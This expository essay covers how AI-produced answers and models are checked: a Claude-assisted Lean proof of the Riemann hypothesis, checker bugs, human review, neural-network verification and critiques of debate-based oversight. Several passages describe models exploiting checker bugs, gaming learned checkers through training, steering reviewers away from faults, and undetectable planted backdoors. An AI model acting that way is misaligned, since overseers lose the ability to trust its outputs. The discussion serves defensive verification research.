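The largest test of this approach so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. The generalized hypothesis is a similar conjecture about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Gary Miller's 1976 primality test runs in polynomial time if the generalized hypothesis is true.

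On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of both versions. He had found the proof with Claude. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Press accounts of the proof's status differ, mainly because they date from different days. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) described it as unverified, which was correct on the day of the announcement but out of date a day later.

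Lean's developer and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, issued a joint statement on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The certification refers only to the original hypothesis.

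The evidence for the generalized version comes from Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of his checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all the files compiled and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function, but not the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that some complete re-runs were still in progress on 22 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

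The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not confirmed this one. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. This does not contradict the Lean checks, since the institute has not reported any fault in the proof.

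### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file. But it can't check whether that theorem is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out when Alpöge's files were released. People have to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

In May, González (2025), *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof that a condition of his was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line whose comment called it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. A theorem about a placeholder need not apply to the real function. For example, if the placeholder always equals 1, it has no zeros, so any claim about where its zeros lie is true.

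Alpöge's proof is much better protected, because other people had already written the formal statement it had to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement is that if s is a zero of the zeta function, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then its real part is 1/2. It has to mention 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a value, so Mathlib assigns one. A mathematician can compare this statement with the textbook version in minutes, although checking the underlying definition of the zeta function takes longer. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Mathlib statement.

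Sometimes the formal theorem is narrower than the published claim but still useful. Root.cz reported that OpenAI's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis establishes a weaker time bound than the paper claims, so Lean's kernel checked the refutation but not the paper's exact running time.

Bürgisser's theorem linking P ≠ NP to VP ≠ VNP also relies on a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but for the zeta functions of number fields. Alpöge's theorems about Dirichlet L-functions do not cover these zeta functions in general, so Bürgisser's theorem still depends on that hypothesis.

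A statement is also weak if nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, a theorem about every even prime above 2 is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such primes. One useful test is to try to derive known consequences from the formal theorem, which will usually fail if the statement is too weak. Sutherland did something similar when he checked whether the proof also yields other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

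### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is software, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. A bug that lets a false proof through would be especially dangerous with learned provers, because training on the checker's verdicts rewards any proof that passes, including one that exploits the bug.

The main protection against kernel bugs is to run several kernels written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one is faulty. Lean's Kernel Arena runs kernels on a common set of tests, including ones written in C++, Rust and Haskell. Agreement is weaker evidence if the kernels share a design, or if the logic they all implement is inconsistent.

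One can also prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean itself, partly so that people can prove theorems about it. Two of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one, according to Mint. If that guarantee includes the consistency of Lean's logic, it must rest on an extra assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

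Lean source files can also run code while they compile, so a malicious author could try to interfere with the check. The Lean and Mathlib teams therefore ran their checkers on an exported copy that contains only the proof and no executable code.

### Proofs too long to check or to understand

An exact checker is useful only if it can finish. Alpöge's proof was long but still practical to check. Head Topics reports that con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another independent kernel, nanoda, in 27 minutes 42 seconds. In a third, lean4lean, five files reached the step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. A check that stops at such a limit leaves open whether the proof is correct.

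The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. According to a September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the factor is probably very large in complexity theory, and this is probably why so few of the field's theorems had Lean proofs. AI systems have since produced several. Alpöge's proof has no human version to compare it with. Many outlets reported his mention of a 250,000-page draft as fact, but he later apologised and said the figure was a joke. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. That would be less than half a per cent of the original.

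Even a short formal proof may leave people without an explanation. IBTimes Australia reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. Alpöge has said that he is not an expert in parts of it. This hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem, such as a user of Miller's test, but it does matter to anyone who wants to extend the method to other functions or learn why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation.

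In an earlier case, Anthropic did both kinds of checking. After Claude found new results about the zeros of the zeta function, two of the company's mathematicians studied them to understand how the results related to previous work. Meanwhile, Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version that passes Comparator.

### When the verifier is a person

People often review a model's answer themselves, and they make mistakes that a fixed program would not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory of interactive proofs to this case. In its setup, a person questions a language model about a claim that is either true or false and checks the details it supplies. The person accepts after enough checks pass, and rejects if one fails or time runs out. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence.

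The theorems require upper bounds on how often each check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Given these bounds, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model answers. The probability that a true claim passes is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and that the person checks correctly.

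Suppose a person carries out Freivalds's test for a matrix product. Each trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2. If the person also makes a slip in at most 5 per cent of trials, and a slip always gives the wrong verdict, then a false product passes one trial with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525.

| Rate of slips | Trials | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
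|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.11% | 90% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.16% | 60% |

Someone with a slip rate of 1 per cent can use between five and ten trials to accept at most 5 per cent of false products and at least 90 per cent of true ones. At a slip rate of 5 per cent, no number of trials guarantees both. A program that makes no slips can add trials until the error is small enough.

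Several small checks can still be better than one large one, because people make fewer mistakes on easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five random checks of a matrix product meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. However, they assumed the difficulty of each task rather than measuring it.

The checks also have to be good at exposing errors. Their paper gives the example of a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, a random check finds the fault with probability 1/50. The organiser would need 149 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Checking every requirement in turn takes at most 50 checks and always finds the fault, if the organiser makes no mistakes. One trial of Freivalds's test is far more likely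 to expose a single fault than one of these random checks.

A model's answers can also steer the reviewer away from a fault. The protocol lets the reviewer ask follow-up questions, but in each round the reviewer must also, with a probability set beforehand, make a standard check, such as testing a randomly chosen requirement. The reviewer therefore has some chance of finding the fault however the conversation goes.

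Nobody has yet shown that human reviewers meet these conditions on realistic tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, but a second language model played the reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

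## Checking a learned model instead of its answers

Checking answers one at a time helps only if there is time for the check and a fallback if the answer fails. An aircraft on a collision course has neither, so whoever approves its software wants to know beforehand that the advice will be right. Running a neural network once shows what it advises in one situation. But the claim that it advises a turn whenever another aircraft is close and straight ahead covers every input in a region, far more than anyone could test.

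A single bad input disproves the claim that a network has no bad inputs, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. The claim itself may have no short proof, because it resembles the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

### A network with two neurons

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method on a network with one input x and two neurons, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x), whose output is A + B.

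At least one input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The input 0.5 does, since A is then 0.5 and B is 0.

Suppose instead that we want to prove that no input from −1 to 1 gives an output above 1. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Neither A nor B can exceed 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too high to prove the claim because it doesn't account for the fact that A and B are never both positive. We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, B is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, A is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

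Once we know which neurons are on (passing their sum through) and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and finding its largest output is a linear program like the bakery's. But n neurons have 2^n possible on/off combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

### Why finding a bad input is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that 3-SAT reduces to finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network. Take the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" from the formula F. The neuron

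ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3))

outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. Subtracting its output from 1 therefore gives 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. With one such neuron for each of F's six clauses, the network can add up the results, and the total is 6 only for the satisfying assignments 011 and 101. A program that can tell whether any input gives a total of 6 can tell whether F is satisfiable.

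This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 1/2, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in the unsatisfiable formula G. The original proof adds neurons to exclude fractions, but the condition it puts on those neurons still allows 1/2. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 for each variable x excludes all fractions. This expression equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The network for F then has nine neurons.

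*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the proof, one showing that the problem is NP-hard and the other that it is in NP. It also shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. The obvious certificate for membership in NP is the bad input, but *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the input's values are real numbers, which could need any number of digits. A better certificate lists which neurons are on. The checker can then find a suitable input by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

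So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always find a bad input when one exists. Unless NP = coNP, some networks with no bad inputs also have no short proof that they have none.

### Networks with 300 neurons

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its input is five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its output is one of four kinds of turn or "clear of conflict". Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

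| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| After "weak left" and with a large vertical distance, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
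| With a large vertical distance, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | |

The counterexample in the third row took 11 hours to find, but checking it takes one run of the network, or roughly 13,000 multiplications. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong.

Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for the 41 proofs in the second row, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. It splits on a neuron only after several attempts to adjust the values have failed, and fixing about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. The time also depends on the size of the region. For one test input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing each number by up to 0.01 never alters the advice. Allowing changes of up to 0.1 raised the time to four hours.

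### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each tool had just under two minutes for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

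The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. Like most of the leading tools, it uses graphics chips to compute bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, as we did with A and B. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since some networks with tens of millions have only two inputs. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions about much smaller image classifiers, though the questions were chosen to include many hard ones. A benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, uses versions with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark concerns chatbot safety,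 but the network to be checked is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs don't cover that step.

The organisers can easily check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool claims that no counterexample exists, the claim counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. To catch such errors, one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. Another turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, and it is known which half are satisfiable.

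Unlike the SAT Competition, VNN-COMP doesn't yet require a proof when a tool claims that a network has no counterexamples, so anyone who relies on that claim usually has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal. Many tools also reason as if the network used exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so an input very close to the limit may pass on one computer and fail on another.

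### Average behaviour and PAC verification

Many claims about models concern averages, such as "this model classifies 95 per cent of the hospital's scans correctly". We can check such a claim by testing the model on randomly chosen scans whose correct labels we know. By a standard bound, about 18,400 labelled scans are enough to estimate any model's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence.

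It is harder to check that no other model of the same kind would do much better. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification for this purpose. A prover offers a hypothesis, which is a rule for labelling inputs, and claims that its error rate is close to the lowest in a given class of hypotheses. The verifier has some random labelled examples and may question the prover. An honest prover should succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one should almost never get a bad hypothesis accepted.

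As with the shortest tour, half of the claim is about every alternative, but here the evidence can be short. Suppose each hypothesis in the class calls a patient ill if a blood value is at least some threshold t. The prover points out that 10 per cent of all patients are ill with values below 5, and another 10 per cent are healthy with values above 5. If t is at most 5, the hypothesis is wrong about those healthy patients. If t is above 5, it is wrong about those ill patients. Every threshold therefore has an error rate of at least 10 per cent, and the verifier can confirm this by estimating just those two percentages.

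Learning a single threshold takes few examples, even without a prover. Verification needs fewer examples than learning when there are many thresholds, such as a separate one for each of d clinics. Learning them all takes a number of examples proportional to d. If a prover lists the relevant percentages for every clinic, the verifier can test whether its examples fit the list as a whole. This takes only about √d examples, because the verifier doesn't need a separate estimate for each clinic. For 10,000 clinics, that means about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors and the required accuracy.

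The number d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that verification always needs at least on the order of √d examples. For some classes, including one that Goldwasser and her co-authors constructed, verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

Verification can also use data that is easier to get than the data used for learning. Some learning methods need labels for inputs the learner chooses, while the verifier may have only random examples. Ngo and Kim (2026) explain in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier can ask the prover for the missing labels and hide among its questions some inputs whose labels it already knows.

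### Leaving most of the evaluation to the model's owner

Suppose a company claims that 95 per cent of its chatbot's replies are harmless, and an expert has to judge each reply. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can leave most of this work to the company. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a random sample of conversations, the company judges them all, and the auditor then picks a few at random to recheck.

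Let g be the gap between the errors the auditor must tolerate and those it must catch. If it must accept a claim that is off by at most one percentage point and reject one that is off by more than three, g is 0.02. The company judges on the order of 1/g^2 = 2,500 replies, and the auditor on the order of 1/g = 50. The auditor needs fewer because shifting the average by 0.02 requires misreporting at least 2 per cent of the verdicts. In that case, 150 random rechecks have a less than 5 per cent chance of missing every false verdict.

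The auditor still has to draw all 2,500 or so conversations itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that questioning can't avoid this in general, because a smaller sample doesn't contain enough information about the average. If a program generates the test conversations from random bits that both sides can reproduce, the auditor needs only about 50 of them, but the result then applies only to generated conversations. The company must also leave the model unchanged once the auditor has drawn the sample.

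Human judges often disagree, which limits what the auditor can establish. Let κ be the average disagreement between the company's judges and the auditor's. The protocol works only if g is greater than 2κ. If the two sides give opposite verdicts on 5 per cent of replies, g must exceed 10 percentage points, so the auditor can't use this method to tell a chatbot that is harmless 95 per cent of the time from one that is harmless 90 per cent of the time. The auditor must also judge more replies when g is close to the limit. At g = 0.12, this level of disagreement raises the number from on the order of 8 to on the order of 300.

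### Two provers who compete

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a verifier who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one protein takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point by the methods of 2021 takes on the order of 100 labelled examples that the prover hasn't seen, each requiring an experiment. With two provers, at least one of them honest, the verifier needs only one experiment.

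The verifier asks both provers each question. If they agree, the answer is correct, since one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the verifier works out the answer itself and then relies only on the prover who was right.

If both models are very accurate, they may disagree on only one input in a billion, and a random sample would almost certainly miss all such inputs. Only these inputs affect which model is better, so the provers have to find them. The protocol lets the verifier make sure that the inputs they supply are a fair random sample. If all inputs are equally likely and an answer is simply right or wrong, the verifier chooses, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The number of bits exchanged is (1 + 1/ε^2) times a polynomial in the input length. For other distributions and measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε.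 A verifier with only one prover would need to know the true answer for almost every input to do as well.

The verifier needs the probability of each input and the ability to test any input it chooses. Canetti and colleagues prove that without both, the number of true answers it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. The provers may also need exponential time, because finding the rare inputs can be as hard as 3-SAT. The protocol is therefore practical only if the provers already have substantial information about where the models differ.

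### A certificate for everyone's data

The methods above involve a separate conversation with each verifier. Ngo and Kim let a learner publish a hypothesis and a certificate once, so that anyone can later check whether the hypothesis is valid for their own population. They consider algorithms that learn by querying averages, each answered to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is one example. At each step it queries how the average error would change if the weights changed slightly, and the next query depends on the answer.

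This dependence increases the number of examples needed for learning. If every question builds on earlier answers from the same data, the algorithm can end up fitting quirks of that data. The best known methods need on the order of √k/τ^2 examples for k questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The certificate is the list of all k answers. If the algorithm makes no random choices, these answers determine all the questions, so a verifier can compute every question before using its own data. It can then check all the answers on one sample of only on the order of log k/τ^2 examples.

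For a million questions and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula for learning gives about 10 million examples. By a standard bound, about 88,000 examples are enough to estimate a million averages to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, if the averages are fixed in advance.

The verifier needs a fresh random sample from the target population, because a dishonest learner who had seen the sample could tailor the certificate to it. The verifier must also repeat the algorithm's steps to work out the questions, so the certificate saves data but not computing time. For algorithms that make random choices, Ngo and Kim's certificates are convincing only if the learner's computing power is limited, and the proof replaces a hash function with an idealised random function.

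### Failures too rare to test for

A model can pass any of these average-case checks and still fail badly on a few inputs. Some of these failures may be deliberate. In 2022, Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant flaws that no efficient tester can detect by querying the model. External filters on a model's inputs also have limits. In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that if certain puzzles cannot be solved quickly even with many computers, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much weaker than the model can reliably recognise.

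Someone who can read a model's weights might be able to check the model better than someone who can only test it. This depends partly on whether unusual behaviour always has a reason that one can find in the weights and check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such reasons to predict what networks will do on untested inputs.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC published a precise conjecture about such reasons, named after Gowers's principle.

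The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. We make a random circuit by joining many small reversible gates chosen at random. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none would be about 10^−445. A circuit would therefore be extremely unlikely to have property P unless something about its construction explained it. For example, if the circuit always flips the last bit, an input that ends in 0 gives an output that ends in 1. In a circuit with thousands of gates, this might be hard to see.

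The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- if C has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no such π makes V accept.

The string π acts as a certificate, which only has to point to some structure in C that few random circuits have, such as a bit that always flips. It doesn't have to prove that C has property P, so V may accept circuits without the property, as long as they make up at most 1 per cent of random circuits. Neyman asks for this weaker evidence because property P may have no short proof.

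If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof of it, and V could check that proof. Almost no random circuits have the property, so both conditions would hold. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation that relied on an unproved assumption, perhaps from cryptography, might be easier to find.

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this property contains evidence, π, that it is not a typical circuit. Finding π could still be very hard, since the conjecture is only that π exists. If the conjecture is false, every efficient verifier either rejects some circuits with the property, whatever π it is given, or accepts too many typical ones. That would count against ARC's hope that striking behaviour always has a checkable reason. The hope could still hold for neural networks, because training might produce only networks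 whose striking behaviour has such a reason.

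## Whether the complexity argument carries over to learned systems

Some AI safety researchers have used complexity theory to argue that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. If a person can check answers they could not have found, training can reward the answers that pass the check. The argument depends on several premises that the theorems do not prove, and some of these premises are false even if P ≠ NP.

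### The argument as its proponents give it

"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats a human judge as a polynomial-time program and matches ways of training an AI system to complexity classes. If the system imitates people doing the task, the tasks it can learn correspond to P. If the system proposes answers and people only judge them, the tasks correspond to NP, with the answer as the certificate. Debate extends the analogy to PSPACE.

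Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a broader claim in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). He described the idea that evaluating is easier than generating as a general principle that holds in many domains. Besides P and NP, he mentioned sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play as well, and smartphones, which buyers can choose between without being able to build them. Wentworth drew the opposite conclusion from a similar example, the refrigerator.

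Leike expected training on human ratings to start failing once tasks became too hard for people to judge reliably. He proposed giving the judges AI assistants. If one model writes a large program, another can point to a suspected bug, and a person can confirm a bug more easily than find it. He arranged tasks in levels, where people can judge level-one tasks alone and level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level one. Each further level uses an assistant from the level below. He hoped to use such a scheme to train AI systems to do alignment research, which he claimed is also easier to evaluate than to produce.

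He accepted that cryptography has exceptions, and said that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your own signature. Someone in the audience replied that signatures made with a secret key work the other way round, since anyone can verify them but they are very hard to produce without the key. Both were right about their own example, because only the digital signature comes with an exact rule for checking it.

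### A cheap check does not need P ≠ NP

P ≠ NP is not sufficient for the argument. It implies that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but the argument also requires that a research proposal have an exact criterion of correctness and that a trained judge apply it correctly.

It isn't necessary either, because checking can take less work than finding even when both are easy. Suppose we want to put a million different names in alphabetical order by comparing two at a time. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes, so any such method needs at least log2(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, comparisons in the worst case. To check a proposed order, we compare each name with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons. (If the sorter also outputs each name's position in the original list, we can confirm that none is missing without comparing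 any names.) This gap is proven and would remain even if P = NP.

The check is also reliable whether or not sorting is hard. Checking a digital signature, the audience's example, is one of the few checks that are reliable only if some search problem is hard.

### What P = NP would do for checking

If P = NP, people could quickly check more properties than they can now. Take the claim that a circuit C is the smallest one that does its job. It means that for every smaller circuit D, there is an input y on which C and D give different outputs. No general short certificate for such claims is known. If P = NP, we could check the claim as follows:

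1. For a particular D, we ask whether C and D differ on some input. This is an NP question, because y is a certificate, so some polynomial-time program A answers it.
2. We then ask whether there is a smaller circuit D for which A answers no. This is an NP question too, because D is a certificate and we can check it by running A.
3. Since P = NP, a polynomial-time program also answers this second question. If the answer is no, C is the smallest circuit.

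We can repeat this substitution for any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P. People could confirm that a tour is the shortest, or that a network has no bad input of a given length, without any evidence from whoever supplied the tour or network.

The running time grows quickly with each step. Suppose the program for NP questions takes L^2 operations on a question of length L. For L = 1,000, step 1 takes a million operations. The question in step 2 has to describe that run, so its length is about a million, and answering it takes about 10^12 operations. One more alternation would raise this to about 10^24.

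An audience member compared Leike's levels to the polynomial hierarchy, and Leike used the same comparison later in the talk. Taken literally, it implies that P = NP would reduce all his levels to the first, because the judge would not need assistants. The same goes for debates with a fixed number of moves. P ≠ NP is therefore a reason to want help from a more powerful system, but it doesn't make that system's answers any more trustworthy.

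### Worst cases and actual sizes

We can infer little from a worst-case hardness result about how hard a particular check will be. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete, yet some tools answered every question about the collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition. Average-case theory settles such cases only if the instances come from a distribution someone has analysed.

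Membership in NP, or even in P, also does not show that anyone can check an answer of the size that arises in practice. Suppose a reviewer must check that no two lines of a 100,000-line program conflict. This takes about five billion comparisons, one for each pair of lines. The check runs in polynomial time, and a computer that can recognise a conflict will finish it in seconds or minutes. A person who compares one pair a second without stopping would need 158 years. The debate paper's analogy treats human judges as polynomial-time programs, which hides this difference.

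### When almost all candidates are wrong

An exact checker and a fairly accurate learned one can give very different results when right answers are rare. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 answers to a hard problem and only one is right. An exact checker would accept only that answer. A learned checker that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones would also accept about 100 wrong answers. Only about 1 per cent of the answers it accepted would be right, even though it classified 99 per cent of all the answers correctly.

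| Right answers among those proposed | Share right after a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers | After one that accepts 0.01% | After an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 100% |

Correct answers usually get rarer as the search gets harder, so the learned checker is least useful for the tasks where the gap between finding and checking answers should help most.

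Repeating the check may not solve the problem, because a model that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again, and other models trained on similar data may accept it too. Repetition works for Freivalds's test of a matrix product because each trial uses fresh random bits. If a learned checker's mistakes were independent in the same way, three rounds would let through only one wrong answer in a million, and 99 per cent of the accepted answers in the last row would be right.

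The 1 per cent also depends on where the wrong answers come from. If a producer submits 500 wrong answers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, at least one passes with probability above 99 per cent. Training against the checker has a similar effect on a much larger scale, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. The model may then learn to produce mainly the kind of wrong answer that passes, which would raise the rate above 1 per cent. An exact checker does not have this weakness, because it rejects every wrong answer regardless of how the model found it.

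Leike proposed a trial to measure how well people detect flaws with and without assistance. A person or model takes a real response and introduces a subtle flaw. Evaluators see either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and some of them have an AI assistant. In an earlier experiment with summaries, evaluators found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model. A listener objected that an assistant might learn to recognise altered text instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that how much this would matter was an open question.

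The trial is a sensible way to compare assistants, but it can't establish soundness. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a checker misses fewer than one planted flaw in 10,000, one would need to test it on about 30,000 planted flaws with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, whereas the flaws that remain after training are there partly because the checker misses them.

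### Lower bounds on agreement

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that debate has the same weakness, because its guarantee requires a correct and unbiased human judge. Nayebi instead studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree. The model has N agents and M objectives, and each objective assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, with high probability, their estimates of every objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi regards the model as a best case because the agents are honest and have unlimited computing power.

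Nayebi's general lower bound is that in some cases every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N^2 × log(1/ε)

bits. In the hard case, each agent knows a private random number, and they must agree on the total, suitably scaled. Every bit that one agent sends at best halves the range in which the other has to guess. For two agents, one objective and ε = 0.001, fewer than ten bits satisfy the bound. For ten agents and 1,000 objectives it is about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, if the hidden constant is 1.

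The resources required become prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, such as one objective for each of 2^100 situations. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should agree on a small set. The lower bound supports keeping the list short, but it does not show that human values need an enormous one, because it establishes only that hard cases exist.

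The factor N^2 also looks too large. The proof in the 2025 version adds up the bits for every pair of agents, but pairs can share messages. In the hard case, each agent could send its rounded number to a coordinator, who adds the numbers and sends back the total. This takes about 2N messages of order log(N/ε) bits each, far below the stated bound when N is large. The argument about pairs seems to justify only a factor of N.

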